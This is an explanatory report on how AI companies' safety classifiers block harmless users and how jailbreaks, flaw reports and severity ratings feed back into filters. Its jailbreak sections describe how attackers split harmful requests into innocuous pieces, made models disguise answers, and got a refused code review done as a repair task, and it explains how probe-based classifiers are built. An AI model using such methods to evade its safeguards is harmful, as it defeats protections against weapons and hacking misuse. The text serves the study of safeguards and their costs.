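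Reddit posts contain only what annoyed people chose to write, so they can't tell us how many users were annoyed. Nahar and colleagues found that explanations helped only when the refusals they tested were rare. If safety blocks work the same way, a notice that the model has switched will satisfy someone who sees it once a month but do little for a toxicologist who sees it all day.

### The August update

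Over several weeks that summer, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what it should allow and block. The company described harmless uses in detail and asked internal and external experts to comment. It then created new training data based on the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research while letting more harmless questions through.

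Rewriting the rules can do more than correcting individual mistakes. If engineers added the nurse's question to the training data labeled "harmless", the classifier might learn to allow that question and a few close variants. If they wrote a rule that allows people to ask about test results, they could use it to generate examples covering hundreds of tests, including many that nobody has complained about.

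On August 7, Anthropic announced the update, which cut biology fallbacks by 85 percent. The company expected the largest benefit for everyday health and education questions, such as what a lab result means, what might be causing a symptom or how a cell works. Fable remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, and Anthropic still lists them on its help page for the latest Fable models.

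To illustrate such an update with invented numbers, suppose people send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A strict filter catches 990 of the harmful requests and blocks 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 5 percent. After retraining, it catches 980 harmful requests and blocks 7,493 harmless ones, or 0.75 percent, so false positives fall by 85 percent. Anthropic's 85 percent figure covers all fallbacks, including correct ones. By that measure, blocks in the example fall from 50,940 to 8,473, or 83 percent. The two percentages are close because nearly all the blocked requests were harmless.

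Raising the old classifier's threshold could also have cut false positives to 7,493, but the classifier might then have caught only 850 harmful requests (also an invented figure). Retraining does better because it specifically lowers the scores of harmless questions, while a higher threshold lets through every request that scored just above the old one, harmful or not.

Even with retraining, the filter now misses 20 harmful requests instead of 10. In return, 42,457 more harmless requests get through. Whether that is a good exchange depends on H, the average harm from a missed request, and c, the average cost of a wrongful block. The retrained filter is better if

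42,457 × c > 10 × H

which means that H must be less than about 4,246 times c. If Opus can answer most of the blocked questions well, c is small. Most missed requests may come to nothing, but if one in a million contributed to an epidemic, H could still be enormous, and the strict filter would be the better choice. This is essentially Anthropic's argument for blocking so much at launch. It also means that the 85 percent figure cannot settle whether the update was an improvement overall. Anthropic's announcement contains no matching figure for harmful requests that the new classifier misses.

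It is also unclear how much the complaints contributed. In its account of the August update, Anthropic credits expert feedback and its own research, and mentions user feedback only when asking for more. It had planned to refine the classifier since before the launch. Complaints may have shown its staff which harmless uses to describe first, or the company may have made the same changes without them, and someone who complained in June has no way to find out which.

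### What complainants get back

The rule change gave people with everyday health questions what they would have asked for, whether or not they had complained. In the example, though, the filter still blocks 7,493 harmless requests. If each comes from a different person, 7,493 people have no individual remedy and don't benefit from the improvement in the average.

Users whose question is blocked get a notice and, usually, an answer from Opus, although Opus's own safeguards may block the question too. They can edit the question and try again, or send feedback. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains how to ask for a review of a ban, a warning or a hold on an organisation, but not how to ask for a review of a single blocked question.

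Anthropic bills users for biology requests that the classifier blocks before the model has written anything, and charges separately for the answer from Opus. It says the charge for blocked requests is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that false positives are rarest in the categories where it applies. But people whose harmless questions are blocked pay the same charge as attackers, and the help page describes no refund for them.

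Anthropic answered its users collectively in an August post, which explained why it had blocked nearly all biology, what it had changed and what it would keep blocking. A toxicologist could learn from the post that the block was deliberate and that another "false positive" report would probably achieve little. The nurse would learn less, because she couldn't tell from a general explanation whether the classifier had misread her question or the company wanted it blocked.

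### Exemptions for verified users

Some disputes cannot be settled by a better classifier. A security tester and a criminal may type the same request, and Anthropic acknowledges that the difference lies in who they are and whether they have permission. Verified-access programmes check identity and permission in advance and loosen safeguards for people who pass, while the filter stays the same for everyone else.

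The main programmes cover cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers, and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, has two.

| Programme and tier | Who may apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Security teams, and individuals such as independent researchers, on a paid plan | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences | Two weeks, currently longer |
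| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, companies and governments | Its help pages give no target |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses and other organisations, not individuals | Its help pages give no target |

The lower tiers cover mostly defensive work. According to SiliconANGLE, a team with Daybreak Blue can analyse malware or check that a fix works, but needs Red to test whether a newly discovered flaw is exploitable. Newer models may keep their standard safeguards under Blue. OpenAI warns that buying its services does not guarantee approval.

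To apply for Defense Access, individuals must show Anthropic a government photo ID and describe their security work, and they may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without recognised credentials can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. Individuals applying to OpenAI need a paid plan and a physical security key.

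These checks favour people with an established record. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, reports that Anthropic's filter blocked a researcher in the morning and the company approved them about three hours later. The newsletter suggests that published work tied to a particular organisation helps applicants get approved. Such work is evidence of competence, but a careful beginner may not have any.

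Some applicants cannot improve their chances with better evidence. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

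Approved users have a better way to complain than ordinary users, who face a stricter filter and get only the feedback button. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, links to a form for reporting suspected false positives and promises that staff "will review the specific block". OpenAI similarly tells approved users to contact Support if it blocks a clearly defensive request. Neither company promises to lift the block or explain its decision. Still, reviewing a specific block is the closest these programmes come to a remedy for an individual case, and Anthropic offers it to people who have already persuaded the company to trust them.

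Access for biology has opened more slowly. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The program was invite-only in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says researchers can now apply. OpenAI limits its counterpart to select institutions with OpenAI service agreements. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers".

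Neither arrangement suits the nurse. She needs an answer during her shift, so even a two-day decision would come too late for her patient. Her hospital could apply in advance, if it qualified, but it would have to foresee that a nurse might need to ask about ricin.

Rejected applicants have few options. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said that the company expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake, and it offered them an appeal form. The developer yurukusa had complained in June that the programme often rejected individual developers' appeals automatically, though one developer's account is weak evidence of how often this happened. By October the page no longer had an appeals section. Anthropic now tells rejected applicants that they can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence or after something has changed.

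Reapplying may well get someone in, but it is recourse rather than contestation, because the applicant supplies better proof and nobody has to consider whether the first decision was wrong. An applicant who lacked a document can supply it, but one rejected because the company misunderstood their work may not know what to change.

OpenAI may let someone retry a failed verification. If the account remains ineligible, OpenAI says Support cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. The company also found a technical fault in its verification process and removed Daybreak Blue access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and accepted responsibility, but those users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

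## How jailbreak attempts become new defences

Unlike a complaint, which someone has to send, a jailbreak can become training data without the user reporting it, because the company may find the attempt in its own traffic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives research on jailbreaks as one reason for keeping customers' data for 30 days. Companies also take reports from outside researchers and pay testers to look for bypasses.

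Once engineers have a working jailbreak, they try to separate the trick from the question it was used on, since it may work on other questions too. They produce variants of the trick, label them harmful, add them to the training data and retrain. Then they test the new version on attacks, to see how many it misses, and on harmless requests, to see how many it blocks by mistake. Attackers look for another gap, and engineers repeat the process.

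The safety classifier is the easiest part to retrain. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its own safety training may be months behind the latest jailbreaks. A company can update a separate classifier much more often.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic introduced its Constitutional Classifiers in 2025, mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each classifier starts from a constitution, a set of written rules like those the company later revised for Fable 5's biology filter. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the example that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, a tightly controlled group that includes nerve agents. Engineers use the rules to generate artificial examples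 of permitted and prohibited content, add variations, and train the classifier on them. According to a passage from the original paper quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), engineers can respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples, without waiting to collect real attacks.

In Anthropic's tests, 86 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded against an unguarded model, compared with 4.4 percent against one guarded by classifiers. But the classifiers added 23.7 percent to computing costs and refused 0.38 percent of real customer requests.

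*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the original system, which had one filter for incoming messages and another for outgoing answers. Some attackers split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces that passed the first filter. Others got the model to disguise its answer, which worked because the second filter checked only the answer. These attacks also made the model less capable. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent normally, 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under another. The researchers still considered such attacks a concern, because the gap between the two attack scores suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced the model's capability less.

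The developers first replaced the incoming filter with a classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to fool but cost about 50 percent more to run than the old pair. To save money, they then split the work into two stages. A small, cheap classifier screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, which decides whether to block it. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they only trigger a second check. In an early version, it sent about a tenth of all traffic to the second stage.

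The final version makes the first stage cheaper still by using a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the chatbot's internal calculations. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each small piece of text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(harmful) = σ(w·a + b)

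Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is the same function that a reward model uses to turn the gap between two answers' scores into a probability. The chatbot has to compute the activations anyway, so reading them adds almost no computation. During training, the researchers average the totals over several consecutive pieces of text so that one odd word doesn't set off the alarm.

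To compare the systems, paid testers looked for a single strategy that would extract detailed answers to eight questions about such weapons. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost |
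|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | Starting point |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | About 50% more than the separate filters |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier |
| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | Over 40 times cheaper than the single classifier |

The savings are large and clear, but the gains in security are harder to judge because testers found so few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been no stronger than the separate filters, and each query had the same chance of success, testers would have found three or four vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that works on most or all of the target questions, in more than 1,700 hours of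 testing the final system. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without probes, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The final system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges in a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it adds only about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. So a company can sometimes strengthen a filter while blocking fewer people, which weakens the excuse that safety requires tolerating false positives. But like the 5 percent figure for Fable 5, the 0.05 percent is an average over all users, and a toxicologist's rate could be many times higher. It also covers only one model's filters for weapons questions, and those filters were narrower than Fable 5's.

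### Why filters go out of date

Jailbreaks change, so a filter that worked at launch gradually gets worse. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. They took many of the jailbreaks from a website where people posted them and voted for the ones that worked. They used the votes to estimate how widely each jailbreak circulated on a given day. The harmless requests came from WildChat, the set of real chats that Liu and colleagues also used.

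The researchers trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and did not retrain it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 percent.

As a remedy, the researchers let the detector label its own training data. Each week the detector classified the new requests, and the researchers added them to the training set as though every label were correct, then retrained the detector on the larger set. With the threshold set to block 0.1 percent of harmless requests, the retrained detector missed 0.3 percent of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4 percent for a detector that was never retrained. People had labelled only the first month of data, yet the method worked as well as weekly retraining with human labels for everything.

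Retraining works because most new jailbreaks resemble old ones. A detector that recognises last week's version will probably recognise a slightly altered one, and after retraining it can recognise the next alteration too. This approach fails when an attack is completely new. For those attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second tool that tests what a suspicious prompt does. It separates the possible trick from the question, attaches the trick to other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model then answers them. With the threshold set to allow 1 percent false positives, this tool missed 4.1 percent of successful jailbreaks, compared with 0.2 percent for the self-trained detector, but it caught some machine-generated attacks that the detector had missed. The researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts because it makes too many mistakes to retrain a filter automatically.

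The evidence for continual retraining is good but limited. The data date from 2023 and cover only single messages that people wrote by hand. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or adapt to it, but a determined attacker would find out about it and adapt.

Piet and colleagues also assume that the correct label for a given prompt never changes, which matters more to anyone who wants to challenge a rule. The assumption is reasonable if the label means "this prompt contains a trick for getting past safeguards", but poor if the label also depends on a policy about, say, toxicology questions, because the company may decide that the policy was wrong. A detector that trains on its own judgements would then carry the old policy forward week after week. Human labellers are among the few people who might notice that the filter is blocking nurses, but a company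 has little reason to pay for them because human labels didn't improve detection.

### The Fable 5 suspension

In June 2026, all users of two Anthropic models lost access to them because of a single reported bypass. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and only selected partners received it, for defensive security work. Anthropic says the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

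Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of the defences. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon promptly notified Anthropic, but Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also had a call with White House officials already scheduled for June 11, and the matter escalated from there. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

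The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

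Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised the concern in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. The Harvard Law Review notes that Lutnick did not explain in the letter which military intelligence uses the models made possible. Officials were more specific with the press, claiming that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A senior official also said that Anthropic had not taken the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company replied that it had never refused to fix anything.

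Anthropic describes a much smaller problem. It says the Amazon researchers got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

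Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for reporting software flaws, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request. The Atlantic, as quoted by Willison, reports that she said Anthropic was not paying her. She explains in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argues that these requests were defensive, since defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day. She thinks no company could remove a model's ability to help with this work without making it worse at repairing software.

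Anthropic's comparison shows that the outputs in the report gave attackers very little they couldn't have got from a cheaper model. It doesn't show what the technique would have done on a harder target. Known and planted flaws are a poor test of whether Fable would reveal something only Fable could find, which was presumably the government's worry. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. Outsiders had little chance to check this. In June, Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

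Anthropic's technical staff then met government officials almost every day, and more than 80 security experts and executives asked in an open letter for the restrictions to end. The government lifted the controls on June 30. In a short public explanation, Lutnick said that the department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the original decision and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

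### The classifier that followed

Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working with the government. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, and Anthropic says the answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The company also says testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

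The new classifier wrongly flags routine coding or debugging more often than the old one did, and when this happens, Opus 4.8 answers instead. The day after the relaunch, Moussouris wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that she had predicted exactly this. She added that most organisations that need security help will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to make do with the weaker model.

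The list that Anthropic published in July supports part of her complaint. It classes repairing known flaws as benign, and finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk. On Anthropic's own description of the report, most of what the Amazon researchers obtained was therefore work the company would prefer to allow. The exception is the code showing how to exploit a flaw, because Anthropic does intend to stop Fable from generating exploits automatically. A filter that reliably separated the exploit from the repairs would have satisfied nearly everyone, but the company was under pressure to get the model back online and released a filter that blocked more exploits and more repairs.

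Users waited two months for the first substantial improvement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with Fable 5.1, released on September 1. Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for that model because it was better at hacking, and said its filters would still trigger more often than those of Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November Fable 5.2 cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60 percent in early testing. Two cuts of that size would leave about 16 of every 100 original blocks, though the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. Fable still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing.

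### How one person's bypass affects other people

In the Amazon tests, Fable refused to look for flaws in a piece of code but agreed to repair the same code, which involves finding them. Anthropic could have removed this inconsistency by blocking the repair request, on the grounds that the researchers had got round the rule, or by allowing the request to look for flaws, on the grounds that the rule was too strict for flaws that any model can find. The researchers' success is equally good evidence for both changes, but calling it a jailbreak assumes that blocking is the right one.

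Cunningham and colleagues label each exchange in their probe's training set 1 if it contains harmful content that the model should refuse, and 0 if it doesn't. An engineer can tell from a 1 that someone broke a rule, but not whether the rule was right. The label is the same whether the user was a poisoner, someone who got round the rule in protest, or a nurse in a hurry who pretended to be writing a novel.

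An invented example shows how the label can then affect strangers. Suppose a malicious man poses as an emergency nurse and gets a chatbot to tell him something about ricin. The classifier's training data so far contains 1,000 harmless questions about poisoned patients and 10 harmful ones. If the classifier can't tell them apart, it learns to score such questions at 10/1,010, or about 0.01, and a threshold of 0.2 lets them all through. Engineers discover this single attempt and add 500 variants of it to the training data, all labelled harmful. The score rises to 510/1,510, or about 0.34, even though there are no more poisoners among the users than before, and the classifier now blocks every question of this kind, including those from real nurses.

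Engineers could undo the damage by adding harmless examples. In this case, a little over 1,040 more would bring the score back below 0.2. A real classifier would also pick up some differences between the man's messages and a nurse's, so the effect would be less complete. But to add the harmless examples, someone first has to know that nurses ask such questions and decide that they should get an answer. The jailbreak gives engineers a reason to generate harmful examples, but they may hear of the harmless ones only if a blocked user complains and the complaint gets through all the sorting that follows.

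The test on harmless traffic may not reveal the problem either. If 20 requests in a million come from nurses treating poisoned patients, blocking them all raises the overall refusal rate by only 0.002 percentage points. A system that normally refuses 0.05 percent of traffic would then refuse 0.052 percent, and nobody would notice the difference. Engineers would have to test the filter separately on clinicians' questions to catch this.

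### Closing a bypass without a hearing

People who defend fixing jailbreaks quickly have worse cases in mind than the Amazon report, such as the biological weapons that worried Anthropic when it launched Fable 5. If someone finds a reliable way to extract instructions for making such a weapon, the company can't leave the gap open while people discuss whether the rule was fair. Public discussion might also spread the technique. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic plans to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

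This argument is convincing for cases like those. Whoever found the bypass has no good claim to keep using it, and an hour's delay could do far more harm than a few thousand wrongly blocked questions. But the finder rarely has the strongest objection. The programmers who lost routine help in July had not bypassed anything, and the company could have closed the gap first, then heard their complaints without reopening it. It kept refining the filter but set no date for reconsidering the new blocks.

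Anthropic made a similar objection when it was itself shut out. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and complained that the directive gave no specific details. Programmers blocked by the new classifier could press "Send feedback", whereas Anthropic's staff then met almost daily with the officials responsible, and the company had its models back in under three weeks.

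The argument for acting first also depends on correctly judging how dangerous a bypass is. In June, officials saw a national security threat in the Amazon report, Anthropic saw a borderline case, and Moussouris saw a model doing what defenders need it to do.

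## Who decides whether a reported flaw counts

The dispute over the Amazon report was unusually public, but someone has to make a similar judgement whenever a company receives a report of a flaw in its AI. The report may come from an outside researcher or from a red team, a group that deliberately tests a system for harmful or faulty behaviour. Staff first check whether the problem is real and whether the programme covers it, a step called triage. They then rate how serious it is, decide what to do and close the case. The person who reported the flaw can often add evidence during triage, but after that the company usually decides alone.

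### Getting a report to the right people

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many of the researchers they spoke to did not know which reporting channels existed or which flaws each one covered. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. A trick that works on one company's model may also work on others, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so whoever finds it has to contact each company separately.

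Many bug bounty programmes exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic runs its main bounty on HackerOne, a platform where companies receive security reports and pay for some of them. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic limits the bounty to flaws in code and infrastructure and asks people to email the company about jailbreaks and harmful answers. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, gives a different email address for these reports. In July 2026 the company added a separate HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5.

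Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026). In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. Barton-Cooper and Gleave both work with people who look for jailbreaks, so they have an interest in better treatment for testers, but leaving a report of that kind without a human reply is hard to excuse.

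### Triage

In its security policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to make its best efforts to keep the reporter informed. A report earns no reward if staff cannot reproduce the problem from it. They may close theoretical reports, or false alarms from automated scanners, as "Not Applicable". When two people report the same flaw, only the first gets a reward.

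Anthropic then decides, at its "sole discretion", whether a vulnerability exists. It promises to tell the reporter if it finds one and to take steps to fix it, but the policy does not commit it to explaining a rejection. Still, the reporter gets an acknowledgement and a decision on their case, which is more than the company promises to someone who presses "Send feedback".

A reporter can also be right and still have the case closed. Anthropic is working on a broad fix for ways to bypass the permission prompts in Claude Code. It still accepts reports of these bypasses but will probably close them as duplicates if the planned fix covers them. This saves staff from handling the same fault many times, but the flaw may still be there when the reporter's case is closed.

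### Rating a jailbreak

Security teams have long used a shared scoring system, CVSS, to compare software flaws. Jailbreaks had no agreed equivalent when the US government and Anthropic argued over Fable 5 in June 2026. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Its five levels are informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

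| Axis | What it measures | How the scoring works |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | The top score, 4, requires expert-level output or a significant speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0 |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | The score rises as the model does more of the work |
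| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | A public technique gets the full score; one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0 |

If capability gain is zero, the scorer stops and rates the jailbreak level 0. Otherwise, the scorer adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. The scorer can then raise that level, for instance because no quick fix exists, but cannot lower it.

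Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbroken model that does the same today scores zero, because attackers can already find the flaw with any scanner.

The ban on lowering a score makes it harder for a company to play down an embarrassing finding. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to do this, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing. But the ban applies only after someone has scored the four axes. If a company decides that other tools can already do the same thing, it gives the finding a zero on the first axis and the scoring ends. A reporter who disagrees would have to show that those other tools fall short. The draft invites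 comments on the framework by email but has no procedure for disputing a particular score.

The discoverability axis can put careful reporters at a disadvantage. A jailbreak is more dangerous once it is public, so it makes sense to score it higher. But a technique reported privately may then get a lower rating than one posted on social media. If the company fixes high-rated flaws first, the careful reporter may wait longer for a fix.

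Programmers whose work a new filter blocks may have the opposite complaint, that the company has rated a jailbreak too high. They cannot get the level lowered by showing how much harmless work the filter blocks, because none of the four axes measures that. A reassessment might lower the level once ordinary tools have caught up, as with Log4Shell, but the draft sets no schedule for one.

The draft has no corresponding scale for wrongful blocks, but a similar one could measure how much worse the fallback answer is, how many kinds of work the filter blocks, how hard the block is to get round, and how many people it affects. If the fallback answers just as well, the score would be zero. The emergency nurse's blocked question about ricin would score low on breadth but could score high on the first axis if the weaker model also refused. Engineers could then compare the harm from a jailbreak with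 the harm from the filter meant to stop it. If only the jailbreak is rated, they are likely to give its harm more weight.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own CVSS-style rating for jailbreaks. The rating is based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026).

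### Arguing with the panel at DEF CON

At DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, people who reported flaws in a language model could argue their case in person with the judges. In August 2024, organisers gave participants two days to find flaws in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part and filed 200 reports. A panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 prize fund.

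Participants had to show that the model did not match its model card, a document that states what a model is for and how well it performs. The panel asked whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the card. The card gave participants a public standard to argue from.

The panel sent most reports back at the first stage of review because the flaw seemed insignificant. Typically, the participant had shown a known kind of failure but not that it was systematic. If a hypothetical model card claims that a filter stops 95 percent of harmful requests, one request getting through is consistent with that claim, but 40 out of 100 getting through would contradict it.

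One participant, a security engineer, first submitted single prompts that got past the filter, and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. During the first day, the panel introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples and kept $500 awards for systematic flaws. Participants then submitted many low-effort jailbreaks, so the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the day. The engineer was frustrated again, but after several discussions with the panel he produced stronger evidence and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus. He earned $2,350 in all.

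Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the card seemed to endorse using OLMo for legal advice. The researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The panel accepted the finding and changed the card to rule out legal advice. This changed what the developer promised, but the model behaved as before. McGregor and colleagues expected the reports to help improve later versions of the model and its filter.

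The arguments also helped the panel. While processing reports, its members discovered that the organisers had connected OLMo to its safety filter in an unexpectedly permissive way. When the filter detected a harmful request, it sent OLMo an instruction to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants could show that the system was failing, but they had little chance of working out why because they could not see this arrangement.

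The exercise still falls short of an independent hearing. The panel came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes, and changed its criteria partway through. Volunteers helped participants argue their case, and the software logged every prompt and answer, so nobody could hide failed attempts. But the published account comes largely from the panel's side, and a company with millions of users could not offer everyone an in-person conversation.

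The nurse would face the same demand for systematic evidence. Her screenshot shows one question blocked by mistake, and Anthropic already says its filters block some harmless questions. To prove a systematic flaw, she would need to show that the filter blocks clinical questions about poisoning far more often than the company intends. A hospital or professional association could test a few hundred such questions, but she would hardly have time to do so during a shift.

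She would also need a judge who understands toxicology. McGregor and colleagues found that some reports required legal, medical or cultural expertise, and that whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it. They recommend that an organisation unable to judge flaw reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and having the model refuse. This is sensible if the model might otherwise give dangerous advice that nobody at the company can check. But a chatbot could then refuse the nurse because its developer has no one qualified to assess her complaint.

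### When the reporter works for the company

Red teamers inside a company can speak directly to the people who build the system, but those people may have reasons not to listen. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or did closely related work, including company employees, contractors and university researchers. More than half had been doing the work for less than a year.

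The researchers call their first finding organisational resistance. Testing often began after engineers had built the product, when a serious flaw could force expensive changes and delay the launch. One tester said his team had broken into the system behind a weather-prediction product and paused its sensors. The engineers defending the system could not fix the problem because it lay in the basic design. Managers at first liked some of the team's fake disaster reports and considered using them for publicity, but later became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The tester said, "They want the blue team to win", meaning the defenders.

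The second finding, organisational inertia, concerns what testers think to look for. Testers who worked closely with developers tended to attack a model in ways its defenders already expected. One manager told testers to avoid any strategy documented online, assuming engineers had already fixed it. Outside experts sometimes missed problems too. Psychologists advising on a therapy chatbot understood the standard questionnaires but did not foresee that people would be confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them.

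Ren and colleagues' third finding is "mediocracy", their term for doing just enough to satisfy a regulator. In one government project, testers received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot produce them. They could easily miss a harm that involved none of those terms. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, since regulators would go after the worst.

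These individual accounts, all from one country, show that testers can fail to get a finding accepted for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Defenders also often outnumbered testers. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. These accounts cannot show how often such things happen at Anthropic or OpenAI.

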